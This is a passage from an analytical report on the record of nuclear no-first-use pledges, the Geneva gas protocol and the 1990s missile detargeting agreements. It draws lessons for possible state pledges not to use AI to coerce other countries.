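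India's pledge is harder to explain with respect to China, which is stronger in both conventional and nuclear weapons. A weaker state might be expected to keep the option of first use, as Pakistan does. But in 1998 India had no deployed missile that could reach Beijing, and an Indian nuclear strike on a Chinese army in the Himalayas would have invited a much larger reply. China had also pledged not to strike first. India therefore gave up an option that it could not safely use against China and did not need against Pakistan.

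Indian ministers have hinted that India's no-first-use pledge could change. In August 2019 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said that India had kept strictly to no first use, but that "what happens in future depends on the circumstances". India has since reaffirmed its pledge. Still, most governments, including some that would never admit it, seem to treat such promises as conditional in the way Singh described.

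### China's offers of a mutual treaty

China has at least twice asked the other four NPT nuclear states to join it in a no-first-use treaty. It proposed a draft in 1994, and in July 2024 it submitted a two-page working paper, China's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), to a preparatory meeting for the 2026 NPT review conference. The text on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website proposes a treaty of unlimited duration, to which states could attach no reservations. A party could still withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

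Critics see the offers as propaganda. Alberque makes the fullest version of this charge, arguing that China times the offers to distract from its own nuclear programme. Alberque also objects that the treaty would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and that it would let a state with strong conventional forces attack its neighbours without fearing a nuclear response. For example, an American pledge might make China bolder over Taiwan.

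China gives up little by making these offers. It has already made the pledge, so it would have to do little more than sign a treaty, while the other four nuclear-weapon states would have to change their policies. The chance that they will accept is also small, as it was when Brezhnev issued his challenge in 1982.

China Daily's *Working paper on no-first-use of weapons policy* sets out China's case that a mutual pledge would make the nuclear balance more stable and help to carry out Article VI of the NPT, under which the nuclear states agreed to pursue disarmament. Non-aligned countries have also promoted no first use, though as "an interim measure and not as a substitute to nuclear disarmament", as quoted in Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU*. Their support shows that the idea appeals to countries that have no need to justify China's arsenal.

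Chinese experts also argue that the pledge has shaped the country's forces. Mount quotes the retired general Pan Zhenqiang, who wrote in 2018 that China "would need to greatly expand its nuclear arsenal" to abandon no first use. This was a good argument at the time, but China has since greatly expanded its arsenal, so Pan's reasoning now gives other governments a reason to worry that China could abandon the pledge.

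The offer could still be useful even if its motive is propaganda. A treaty would add a legal obligation to China's unilateral promise. Mount doubts that either country's planners would rely on a no-first-use statement, but thinks talks about one could help each side understand when the other might use nuclear weapons. Washington could hold such talks without making the pledge.

### What a leader in AI would give up

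A state that trails in AI is in much the same position as China was in 1964. It has little prospect of coercing the leader with AI, so it gives up little by promising not to. The promise may be sincere, but it is almost no evidence of what the state would do if it caught up. This caution applies to Chinese statements about restraint in AI as long as China is behind.

A state that leads in AI would give up more by making the pledge, so rivals could learn more from it. Suppose again that a rival sees a 40% chance that another state is hostile. If that state trails in AI, it might make the pledge 95% of the time if benign and 90% of the time if hostile, so a pledge would lower the rival's estimate only to 39%. If it leads, a benign government might make the pledge only half the time, because it has uses for its advantage and allies to consider, and a hostile one perhaps 10% of the time. A pledge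 would then lower the rival's estimate to 12%.

These numbers assume that the pledge is more than empty words. The leader's silence would be only modest evidence of bad intentions, because many benign leaders would also stay silent. Similarly, American presidents who could hardly imagine using nuclear weapons first still declined to rule it out. In this example, the leader's silence would raise the estimate to 55%.

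The nuclear record suggests that the stronger side is most likely to make the pledge when it can get what it needs by other means. A country with strong conventional forces and a large economy may have little need to coerce anyone with AI. But the United States was in a similar position with nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and its allies' fears helped keep it from pledging no first use.

Allies could well object to a non-coercion pledge too. A small country with a powerful neighbour might count on the leader to threaten AI-enabled cyber-attacks if that neighbour invaded. That threat is coercive because it is meant to make another state hold back, so a broad pledge would rule it out. The leader could make an exception for defending allies, but its rivals would then have to trust it not to interpret "defending" too broadly. The leader could also strengthen its allies' own defences before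 making the pledge, as Bundy and his co-authors recommended for NATO. Germany opposed no first use when it faced Soviet armies and proposed it once they had gone, so an ally's objections may depend on how safe it feels without the threat.

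## Do pledges change what armed forces plan and train for?

A pledge could constrain the government that made it even if no rival believes it. Armed forces plan and train according to official policy, and they are bad at doing things they have never practised.

### How a pledge could bind from the inside

Military staffs write war plans from guidance that political leaders approve. If that guidance rules out using nuclear weapons first, planners have no authority to prepare a first strike and units have no reason to rehearse one. A weapon useful only for striking first becomes harder to justify in a budget, and ambitious officers specialise in other missions. After 20 years, a leader who wanted to strike first might find no plan for it and few people trained to carry it out. The leader could still give the order, but the attack would take longer to prepare and be more likely to fail.

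A pledge also gives officials who favour restraint a text to cite. According to Mount, officials in Washington fight over the wording of a policy review or a speech because agencies will later have to interpret and implement it. Once the president has approved the text, the debate often pauses.

Mount still doubts that a presidential no-first-use statement would change much by itself. Someone would have to turn it into detailed guidance and keep pressing the agencies to follow it. A president could also issue the guidance without the statement, for example by telling planners that the size and readiness of the force should not depend on destroying an enemy's weapons first. Mount thinks this would be easier than a public pledge, because allies and Congress would be less likely to notice and object. Rivals would also be less likely to notice, so the guidance would reassure them less.

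A state's military plans may match its pledge only because the pledge described existing plans. A government whose generals already think first use is pointless can promise to forgo it without giving up anything it values. Timing helps to show whether a pledge changed the plans. If it did, the plans should change after the pledge and stay changed when the government's military needs shift.

### Soviet and Warsaw Pact planning

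In July 1982, a month after Brezhnev's pledge, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that the pledge would mean stricter rules for training troops and staffs, for deciding what weapons they had and for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches. This was an unusually direct claim that a pledge would change what an army did. But Ustinov was addressing much the same audience as the pledge, so his article is weak evidence that anything changed.

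The Soviet General Staff had in any case turned away from nuclear weapons years earlier. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews that researchers for a Pentagon contractor conducted with former Soviet officers and officials at the end of the Cold War. A Defence Ministry study had shown in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The interviews indicated that the country had followed a no-first-use policy since the mid-1970s. The General Staff concentrated on conventional operations because it believed its advantage there could win a war in Europe without nuclear weapons.

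Lieutenant General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for a senior member of the General Staff, described the resulting plan to Hines, Mishulovich and Shull for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). After a NATO attack, Soviet forces would counter-attack and advance 500 km in about a week, losing half their tanks. They would use conventional weapons to destroy NATO's nuclear launchers and storage sites. If they saw NATO preparing to launch nuclear weapons, they would try to strike first with their own. Batenin was confident that Soviet forces would notice these preparations, because they expected to detect NATO crews mounting warheads and were listening to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network.

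That plan would have broken the pledge. A state that fires nuclear weapons at missiles still on the ground is the first to use them, even if the enemy was about to launch. The plan was also dangerous because conventional attacks on NATO's nuclear weapons would have given NATO a reason to prepare to use them, and those preparations were the signal for a Soviet nuclear strike.

The witnesses disagreed about how seriously Moscow took pre-emption. By one account, Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told the interviewers that it had not been technically possible until very recently, and that Soviet leaders would have taken too long to decide. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) concludes that the military would have preferred to strike first but deeply doubted that it could. It therefore prepared extensively to launch on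 warning or to retaliate.

The East German army's files, about 25,000 of which survived German unification in 1990, are more alarming. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) reports that the Warsaw Pact planned to advance through West Germany along at least five routes and reach the Spanish border by about the 35th day. Between 78 and 90 tactical nuclear weapons were available to support the East German troops, and planners had already chosen targets. The exercises Boll describes can be compared with the dates of the Soviet and Warsaw Pact declarations.

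| Date | Exercise or declaration | Nuclear content |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Staff exercise | Attack "with or without Nuclear Weapons" |
| 1980 | Exercise under East German direction | Commanders decide to use nuclear weapons; leading troops receive 75 missiles and 10 bombs |
| 1981 | Soyuz 81 | Command of a strategic offensive using nuclear weapons |
| June 1982 | Soviet no-first-use pledge | |
| 1983 | Soyuz 83 | The Pact's commander concludes that such a war "forces us to use our entire arsenal" |
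| Mid-1980s | Several exercises | Apparently none |
| May 1987 | Warsaw Pact declares that a world war would be catastrophic, as it moves to a defensive doctrine | |
| 1988 | Several exercises | Nuclear operations return |
| 1989 | Staff exercise | 76 simulated nuclear weapons used on Schleswig-Holstein |
| 1990 | Last two exercises with East German forces | Simulated nuclear attack on NATO |

The pause in the mid-1980s might have been a delayed effect of the pledge and of Ustinov's rules. But the Pact was still rehearsing nuclear war in 1983, and it resumed the rehearsals in 1988 while the pledge was in force.

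These files prove that Pact forces had nuclear weapons assigned to them and practised using them in an offensive, but not that Moscow intended to use them first. An army that expects a war to turn nuclear has to practise the nuclear phase, whichever side uses nuclear weapons first. Boll thinks commanders would have received permission to use nuclear weapons from the beginning of an offensive, but infers this from the exercises, because researchers had not found the procedure for authorising nuclear use. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the contractor's analysts thought people who saw a first-strike policy in the East German files had confused pre-emption with a first strike. Pact planners always expected American forces to start preparing a nuclear strike before the Pact did.

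The interviews also have weaknesses. Officers who had just lost the Cold War had reason to present their old plans as cautious. Many disliked tape recorders, so Hines and colleagues relied on notes for some conversations and on the interviewer's memory for others. The interviews also conflict with the files. According to the interviews, the Kremlin ordered war plans using tactical nuclear weapons, but the General Staff never produced detailed ones. Boll, however, reports that planners had already picked targets. Perhaps the witnesses meant a different level of command, or perhaps they played down what they had done.

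Hines opens his thesis with two opposing judgements of how much deterrence mattered to the Soviet Union. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote that deterrence was a crucial element of Soviet state and military policy from 1963 until 1987. John Dziak, an American intelligence analyst, thought deterrence was mainly for diplomats and propagandists, and that Soviet strategists were preoccupied with fighting wars. Both could be right, since political leaders may be desperate to avoid a war that their officers train to fight. One interviewee recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise, and wanted to be sure it really was an exercise.

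The Soviet case fits the rival explanation better. Soviet planning had moved towards conventional war several years before the pledge, and nuclear exercises continued after it. The pledge may have helped Ustinov impose stricter controls, but the main evidence for that is his own article.

### China's plans and manuals

China pledged no first use about 25 years before it adopted an explicit nuclear strategy. According to *Making China's nuclear war plan* (Lewis and Xue, 2012), the country had no such strategy from 1964 until the late 1980s. In the mid-1980s the Second Artillery, as China's missile force was then called, asked Major General Li Lijing to oversee studies of how it should fight. Li soon reported that this was impossible without a nuclear strategy. In 1987, 50 to 60 experts met in Beijing to draft one, and the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, endorsed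 the final version two years later. It provided for "limited nuclear retaliation", which was consistent with the pledge China's leaders had been repeating for more than two decades.

This is better evidence that a pledge constrained a country's own military planning than anything in the Soviet record. But Lewis and Xue think the pledge also reflected how small and vulnerable China's arsenal was. They remark that "no-first-use" simply sounded better than "avoiding self-destruction". The officers who wrote the strategy still had a small arsenal, so they might have chosen a retaliatory strategy without any pledge.

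*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 405-page classified textbook from 2004, shows what China's missile force taught its officers at the time. Kulacki (2014), a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, translated the most disputed section and quotes the basic rule from the next chapter, which is that the force will attack on the orders of the high command and "only after the enemy has carried out a nuclear attack against our country". Another Chinese military text, translated by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), contains the same rule.

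The disputed section, on "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold", applies when a stronger nuclear power is carrying out heavy conventional attacks that China cannot stop. China might then threaten to use nuclear weapons if the enemy endangered its nuclear power plants, large dams or major cities, or if the country's survival was at stake. The missile force would begin with warnings in the media, followed by displays of force and launch exercises. The strongest signal would be to announce China's intended targets.

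Some early American and Japanese reports described this as a plan for a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Threshold and No First-Use* points out that the section lowers the threshold for threatening to use nuclear weapons, not for using them. Kulacki regards the threat as a bluff, because the textbook repeats the no-first-use rule so often and because carrying out the threat would have invited China's own destruction. If he is right, the bluff could work partly because Americans doubt China's pledge.

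One passage that fits Kulacki's reading badly instructs officers to make sure that, if threats fail, the situation after "switching to nuclear attack" will favour China. It also advises them to consider whether China can do as it says, so that others will believe its later threats. Kulacki interprets the instruction to leave "room to maneuver" as a way to avoid carrying out the threat. That is plausible, but an officer could also read the passage as permission to plan for first use. Kulacki reports that many Chinese experts think their leaders would never choose this option, even though the force may be training for it.

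A classified textbook for the people who would fire China's missiles should be better evidence of military planning than a speech, provided that Beijing did not want foreigners to read it. In Pacific Forum's *Nuclear Disinformation, or Reassuring Policy?*, a former American military attaché in China questions whether that was so. The attaché had very rarely managed to obtain top-secret Chinese documents, yet counted about eight original copies of this textbook around Washington. If China leaked it deliberately, the textbook is more like another public declaration. A leak meant only to reassure Americans would probably have left out the section on nuclear threats, though one meant to frighten them might have kept it in.

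### Training to retaliate, and the argument over exceptions

China's exercises mostly match the retaliation rule. Besides the launch drills under simulated contamination described earlier, crews have practised defending a bunker, launching in haste and repairing a missile that leaked fuel after an enemy strike, according to Global Times' *Chinese Rocket Force exercise ensures nuclear counterattack capability*. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military* describes an anti-nuclear drill in the Gobi Desert with thousands of soldiers and hundreds of vehicles. Both reports rely on Chinese official media, which would be unlikely to publicise a rehearsal of first use. Crews that can launch quickly after an attack could also use that skill to strike first.

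China's spending is harder to dismiss. *China's Nuclear Doctrine* (Xia, 2016) describes the "underground Great Wall", a network of tunnels that the Communist Party leadership ordered in 1979 and that was finished in 1995. Missile crews can live in its bunkers for up to a month after a nuclear strike. A state might build such shelters for several reasons, but they are most valuable to one that expects to be hit first.

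China's alert levels also rise in response to an enemy's nuclear threat. Xia describes three levels, with units normally at the lowest. When there is a warning that an enemy may use nuclear weapons, units move to firing positions or at least prepare to move. At the highest level, missiles are fuelled and have their warheads, and crews wait for an order that only the Central Military Commission can give. *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* (Kristensen, 2009) notes that a Chinese white paper was the first to set out publicly how alert would rise in a crisis. These procedures make an unauthorised launch less likely, but the commission could still order a first strike once units are at the highest level.

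The pledge has also shaped how Chinese experts argue for exceptions. Precise American conventional missiles might destroy Chinese nuclear forces, and a cyber-attack might disable their command system. Some experts have therefore proposed treating such an attack as nuclear, which would let China retaliate with nuclear weapons and still claim to have kept its pledge. A Chinese professor, speaking anonymously, told Xia about suggesting to policy planners that China consider a nuclear response. Planners in both the armed forces and the central government were unenthusiastic.

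That reaction is modest evidence that the pledge has some force inside China. People who wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons had to argue about what counted as first use, and they seem to have lost. Xia quotes the American scholar Larry Wortzel, who found wide acceptance of no first use at all levels of the Chinese military, although nuclear strategists "chafe" at it and younger ones leave open the possibility of abandoning it. But if planners accepted the reinterpretation, they could prepare for first use without changing the pledge's wording. Kristensen and colleagues report the private remarks that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to conventional attacks on its nuclear forces, which suggest that some officials have already accepted it.

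China's conventional missiles make such an attack more likely. Lewis and Xue point out that the missile force keeps nuclear and conventional missiles on the same bases. If China fired conventional missiles early in a war over Taiwan, its enemy could not be sure whether they carried nuclear warheads, and might destroy nuclear missiles when it hit back. The pledge restricts only the use of nuclear weapons, so it did not stop China from basing the two kinds of missile together.

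A third possibility is that the pledge and the plans have the same cause. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* emphasises the beliefs of Mao and Deng Xiaoping in explaining why China kept such a small and vulnerable force for three decades, even though this weakened its deterrent. Both leaders thought that nuclear weapons were useful for resisting nuclear threats but not for fighting wars. Leaders with those beliefs would have made the pledge and approved the retaliatory plans even if neither influenced the other. If so, recent changes in China's forces are worrying partly because they may show that its leaders' beliefs have changed. Mount sees the build-up, low-yield weapons and preparations for launch on warning as signs of such a shift.

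### India's exceptions and new options

In January 2003, less than five years after its nuclear tests, India's government openly changed its pledge. It published a summary of its doctrine that included an exception for biological and chemical attacks, including those on Indian forces anywhere. A government that thought its promise was meaningless would not have needed this exception, because it could have simply ignored the promise in a war. The revision also shows how easily officials could loosen the pledge once they wanted more freedom.

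Under its 2003 doctrine, India would respond massively even if Pakistan used one small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. If India destroyed Pakistani cities in response, Pakistan would probably destroy some Indian cities, so Pakistan might doubt that India would carry out the threat. An Indian government might therefore be tempted to destroy as many of Pakistan's nuclear weapons as possible before they could be launched.

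The political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in 2019, in *India's Counterforce Temptations*, that India might be developing that option. They pointed to India's more accurate missiles, better surveillance and work on missile defence, which together could give it a limited ability to disarm Pakistan. They also cited remarks by former officials, including Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser. He wrote in 2016 of a "grey area" in which India might strike first if it was certain that another nuclear state was about to launch. Like the Soviet plan that Batenin described, such a strike would be first use by a government that thought of itself as responding.

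Clary and Narang's evidence is mainly about what India could do, and only partly about what its leaders have decided. India also needs missiles to use against China, and accurate missiles and satellites are useful for retaliation as well as for a first strike. Retired officials may speak more freely because they no longer make policy. But the pledge clearly hasn't stopped India from acquiring weapons that would be useful for a first strike. If it constrains India, it does so through plans and training, which outsiders can barely see.

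### Poison gas and the 1925 Geneva Protocol

The promise not to use a weapon first was tested in a world war before nuclear states began making such pledges. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and several other countries joined with reservations, under which the ban applied only towards other members and lapsed towards an enemy if it or its allies used such weapons. In practice, these reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975, but President Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that it would use gas only if its enemies did so first.

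The main powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas by the end of the war but made no significant use of them on the battlefield. The promise not to use gas first does not explain this well on its own. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in Britain, whether or not Germany had used gas. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it because Germany could retaliate and they did not expect gas to be decisive.

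Fear of retaliation explains more of the restraint in using gas than the Geneva Protocol does. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries belonged to the protocol, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither victim could retaliate in kind. Nazi Germany murdered vast numbers of defenceless prisoners with gas but held back from using it against armies that could retaliate. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders had been told that the Allies might have them too.

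Armies were also badly prepared for gas warfare. Britain had little gas in stock when it feared invasion in 1940, and the German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also tried to restrict before the war. Only the restraint on gas lasted, and Legro attributed the difference mainly to what each service was used to doing. Germany's navy believed in submarine raids and Britain's air force in bombing, but most armies thought gas did not fit their way of fighting and neglected it.

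The protocol may have contributed to that neglect, since officers had less reason to invest in a weapon their governments had promised not to use first. But many officers had disliked gas since the First World War, which may have made the protocol easier to accept. The promise was probably most useful as a clear limit that each side could expect the other to enforce by retaliating.

A pledge not to coerce others with AI would have less of this support. An army needs special stocks, protective equipment and trained troops before it can fight with gas, and most of these have few other uses. A government that uses AI to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks, for espionage or defence, may already have much of what it needs to threaten a power grid. The pledge could still stop agencies from planning and rehearsing such attacks, particularly if internal rules on AI use reinforced it, but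 leaders who later decided to break it would need less preparation than they would for gas warfare. The states that most need the pledge would be those least able to retaliate, as Ethiopia was in 1935.

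## What did the detargeting agreements of the 1990s achieve?

In the 1990s the nuclear states promised to stop aiming their missiles at one another. To keep the promise, they only had to change a setting in the missiles' computers, and crews could change it back in seconds or minutes. The promise did not change their attack plans or training, so they did not face the delay of an army that has never planned or rehearsed an attack.

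### The agreements

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the first detargeting agreement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Each would order his country's strategic missiles detargeted by 30 May. They also declared that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, govinfo, 1994). The agreement covered land-based intercontinental missiles and long-range submarine missiles, but not bombers or Russia's thousands of tactical nuclear weapons.

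Britain and Russia signed a similar declaration, with the same deadline, on 15 February 1994. Two weeks later, a British defence minister told Parliament that the declaration "will not affect our planned warhead deployment" (Hansard, 1994).

China and Russia followed on 3 September, and they also promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. PA-X, a database of peace agreements, includes a later statement in which both reaffirmed these promises. Russia had dropped the general Soviet no-first-use pledge only ten months earlier, so it was promising China something it no longer promised every country.

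China wanted the same combination from the United States. Erlanger (1998), in *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*, reported that talks had failed in 1997 because China also insisted on a mutual no-first-use pledge. China gave way in June 1998, when Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced a non-targeting agreement, listed in the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Clinton told reporters that American policy on first use had not changed. Ten days later, a Pentagon spokesman who was asked whether the United States had to do anything to comply replied that its missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998).

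The broadest detargeting pledge came on 1 May 2000, when the five NPT nuclear states declared that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at any State". Their ambassadors sent the text to that year's NPT review conference (de La Fortelle, Sha and colleagues, *Letter dated 1 May 2000*, 2000). Its wording covered every type of nuclear weapon and every country.

### What the crews changed

Aiming a ballistic missile means giving its guidance computer a target. According to the White House (1994), the computers serving each missile store several targets or sets of targets, and a control setting determines which one the missile would use. Until 1994, American crews routinely kept that setting on a target from the war plans.

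After detargeting, American Trident and Peacekeeper missiles held no target. The 500 older Minuteman III missiles had computers that needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so crews aimed the missiles at areas of open ocean. The White House could report only that Russia had described the measures for its own missiles as "comparable".

The most detailed public account of Russian detargeting comes from Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution. In his March 1997 testimony to Congress, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair said that Russian crews had put their missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in the missiles' memory. He said the General Staff could restore those targets on all its silo-based missiles in ten seconds, with one order over a computer network called Signal-A.

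Russian officers gave longer retargeting times, but none long enough to matter much. General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded the land-based missiles, told American television in January 1995 that he could retarget and launch most of them "in a matter of minutes". In 1996 a Russian admiral said that submarines could retarget their missiles in an hour without returning to port. *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (Waller, 1997) quotes both. An hour would be too long for a submarine to respond to missiles already in flight, but would hardly delay a planned attack.

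American officials were vaguer about their own forces. The Pentagon's spokeswoman said that missiles could be retargeted "fairly quickly" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Defense Department Report*, 1994). Blair thought the United States could retarget its missiles as fast as Russia could, and the Federation of American Scientists gives a range of "seconds to minutes".

These times are short even by the standards of nuclear war. Ten seconds is about 1% of the 15 minutes Blair gave for Russia's whole procedure for launching on warning.

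### Why nobody could check

Inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a missile is on a zero flight plan or aimed at Chicago, because the difference is in its computer's memory. A government that let foreign inspectors read that memory might reveal its war plans or how its guidance system works, and the inspectors would learn only how the missile was set at the time of the inspection.

When Congress asked, the Clinton administration's Defence Secretary, William Perry, admitted in a July 1996 letter that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting", as quoted by Weldon (1997), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*. START I, a treaty that required both countries to dismantle weapons, did provide for inspections, and Russian and American inspectors began visiting each other's sites in March 1995. They could check whether a missile was still there, but not where it was aimed.

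Vladimir Kozin of the Russian Foreign Ministry thought detargeting could be verified. In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, he described a scheme in which each side would fix tamper-proof electronic tags to the other's missile computers and read them by satellite. He conceded that this would be difficult for submarines, especially submerged ones. The scheme would also give little or no warning if a missile could be retargeted and launched within a minute or so, because the tag's alert would arrive at about the same time as the launch. In a tense period, a false alert could start a panic.

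Without verification, even well-informed people disagreed about what Russia had done. Kozin wrote that Russia would withdraw the flight programmes from all its strategic missiles, whereas Blair said the wartime targets stayed in memory. Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian defence journalist, guessed in *Strategic Detargeting* (The Moscow Times) that Russian missiles had always received their targets along with the launch signal, so there was "very little to detarget". Blair's account is the most specific, but it rests on his own research, and he named no documents or witnesses in his testimony.

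Clinton nevertheless repeatedly told Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. Representative Curt Weldon, a Republican who wanted more spending on missile defence, counted 130 such statements, many of them at campaign rallies. In June 1997 he proposed an amendment requiring the president to certify whether the United States could verify the claim, how long retargeting would take, and whether a Russian missile launched by accident would return to its old target. Ronald Dellums, the Democrat who spoke against the amendment, objected to its wording but agreed that "we are talking about trying to verify some things we cannot verify". The debate is recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997).

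A government would normally be expected to doubt a promise it receives, but Clinton had a reason to exaggerate this one because he could take credit for the good news. In 1995 and 1996 he went beyond what Russia had promised by saying several times that no nuclear missiles from any country were pointed at Americans. China had rejected a detargeting agreement, and the CIA estimated in 1998 that about 13 Chinese missiles were aimed at the United States.

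### Did detargeting make accidents less dangerous?

Supporters of detargeting argued mainly that it made an accidental launch less dangerous. Anthony Lake, Clinton's former national security adviser, told the Senate in March 1997 that it had "very significantly reduced" the possibility of an accidental Russian launch. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that Clinton said the agreement with China would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. Both claims were wrong as worded, because a missile's target setting does not affect whether it launches by accident, though it may affect where the missile lands.

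Blair testified that an American missile launched by mistake would fall in the ocean. A Russian one, he said, would automatically switch from its zero flight plan to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago, London, Paris or Beijing. If he was right, the effect of detargeting depended on both the country and the kind of mistake:

| How the launch happens | American missile | Russian missile, by Blair's account |
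|---|---|---|
| Technical accident | Lands in the ocean | Flies to its main wartime target |
| Launch without authority | Could easily be given a wartime target first | Flies to its main wartime target |
| Leaders order a launch after a false warning | Flies to its wartime target | Flies to its wartime target |

On this account, the agreement made Russians a little safer from accidental American launches but did nothing for Americans. If Kozin was right that Russia removed the flight programmes, both countries gained some protection. The benefit is therefore uncertain but was probably not zero, and the agreement required almost nothing of either country.

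Detargeting offered no protection against the most worrying kind of mistake, a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm. On 24 January 1995, eight months after the agreement took effect, Clinton told Congress that "not a single Russian missile" was pointed at American children. The next day, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. The alarm set off an emergency conference involving Yeltsin and activated the suitcases through which Russian leaders can authorise a nuclear launch. If Yeltsin had ordered a strike, his forces would have restored the targets as part of carrying out the order.

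China's missiles already posed less of this danger because China stored its warheads separately. A missile launched by accident would probably have carried no warhead, whatever target was programmed into it.

### A political marker and a habit of talks

Officials also defended detargeting as a sign of better relations. The Pentagon's spokeswoman called it "an important symbolic point". When Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, announced their agreement, they also announced joint military exercises planned for 1995, and both described relations as the best in decades. Yeltsin recalled that when the idea first came up on his visit to Britain, people had treated it as something for future generations (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Joint Press Conference in Moscow*, 1994).

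A symbolic gesture can be informative even if it requires no sacrifice. In 1994, an American president who still regarded Russia as an enemy would have suffered politically for announcing that it was not one. But detargeting was more a result of improving relations than a cause of them, and the joint exercises were probably better evidence of trust, since each side would see the other's troops at work.

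The agreements also gave officials practice in discussing their nuclear forces. Clinton and Yeltsin first discussed targeting at their Vancouver summit in April 1993, and military and civilian experts then worked on it for months. Clinton and Yeltsin's *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches* (1998) began work on sharing early-warning data, which deals with false alarms like the one in 1995 much more directly than detargeting does. FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News* follows the contacts up to September 2000, when Clinton and President Putin signed an initiative on strategic stability. The two governments might have begun work on data sharing without detargeting, but an easy first agreement may have helped their experts get to know one another.

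### When relations worsened

In February 2008, Putin said that Russia would have to aim missiles at Ukraine if Ukraine accepted NATO missiles on its territory, according to DW's *Uneasy Neighbors*. This threat made sense only if Russian missiles were not already aimed there, so in a way Putin was relying on the earlier promise. He could make the threat without moving any weapons, and Ukraine could not have checked whether he carried it out.

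On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five NPT nuclear states reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at each other or at any other state (White House, *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races*, 2022). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks later. The statement may have been accurate on the day, and Russia may have left its missiles on the peacetime setting throughout the war, but nobody outside Russia can tell. The promise therefore didn't help other governments judge how much danger they were in.

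The United States continued its safety practice after good relations with Russia ended. In 2011 James Miller, a senior Pentagon official quoted by FAS, told Congress that the United States still aimed all its land- and submarine-based strategic missiles at the open ocean. It had good reason to do so whatever Russia did, because it gave up almost nothing and an accidental strike on another country could start a war.

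### Promises that consist of a setting

A government can truthfully promise that it has changed a software setting, but other states can't see the setting and the government can reverse it in moments. Such a promise is close to pure cheap talk, since a government that planned to attack would give up only a few seconds by making it. It could keep the promise for years and break it in the last minute before an attack. Some proposed AI commitments have the same form, such as a promise that a model's instructions forbid it to help coerce other states. A developer could rewrite those instructions as easily as its model specification, the published account of how its models should behave.

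At a signing ceremony in Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO members. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop aiming the missiles at them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*. Removing the warheads would have been more substantial because it would have slowed any attack, as separate storage does in China, and inspectors could have checked the missiles for warheads but not for where they were aimed.

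## Do the pledges restrain threats as well as use?

A government can keep a no-first-use pledge and still coerce rivals by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, because it never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. A non-coercion pledge would therefore have to rule out threats, but nuclear states have promised much less about threats than about use.

### Which promises cover threats

Until 2010, China was the only one of the five NPT nuclear states with a general promise not to threaten non-nuclear countries. *'All Options Are on the Table'* (Hood and Cormier, 2026) sets out what all nine nuclear-armed states now say.

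| State | Promise not to threaten non-nuclear states |
|---|---|
| China, Pakistan | Yes, unconditional |
| United States, Britain | Yes, since 2010, for NPT members that keep their non-proliferation obligations |
| North Korea | Yes, unless they join an attack with a nuclear state |
| India | Only in a 1999 draft doctrine that it never formally adopted |
| France, Russia | No; their general assurances cover only use |
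| Israel | No |

France and Russia have ratified protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties that bar them from threatening countries in some regions with nuclear weapons. Russia has made this commitment to Mexico, for example, but never to Japan.

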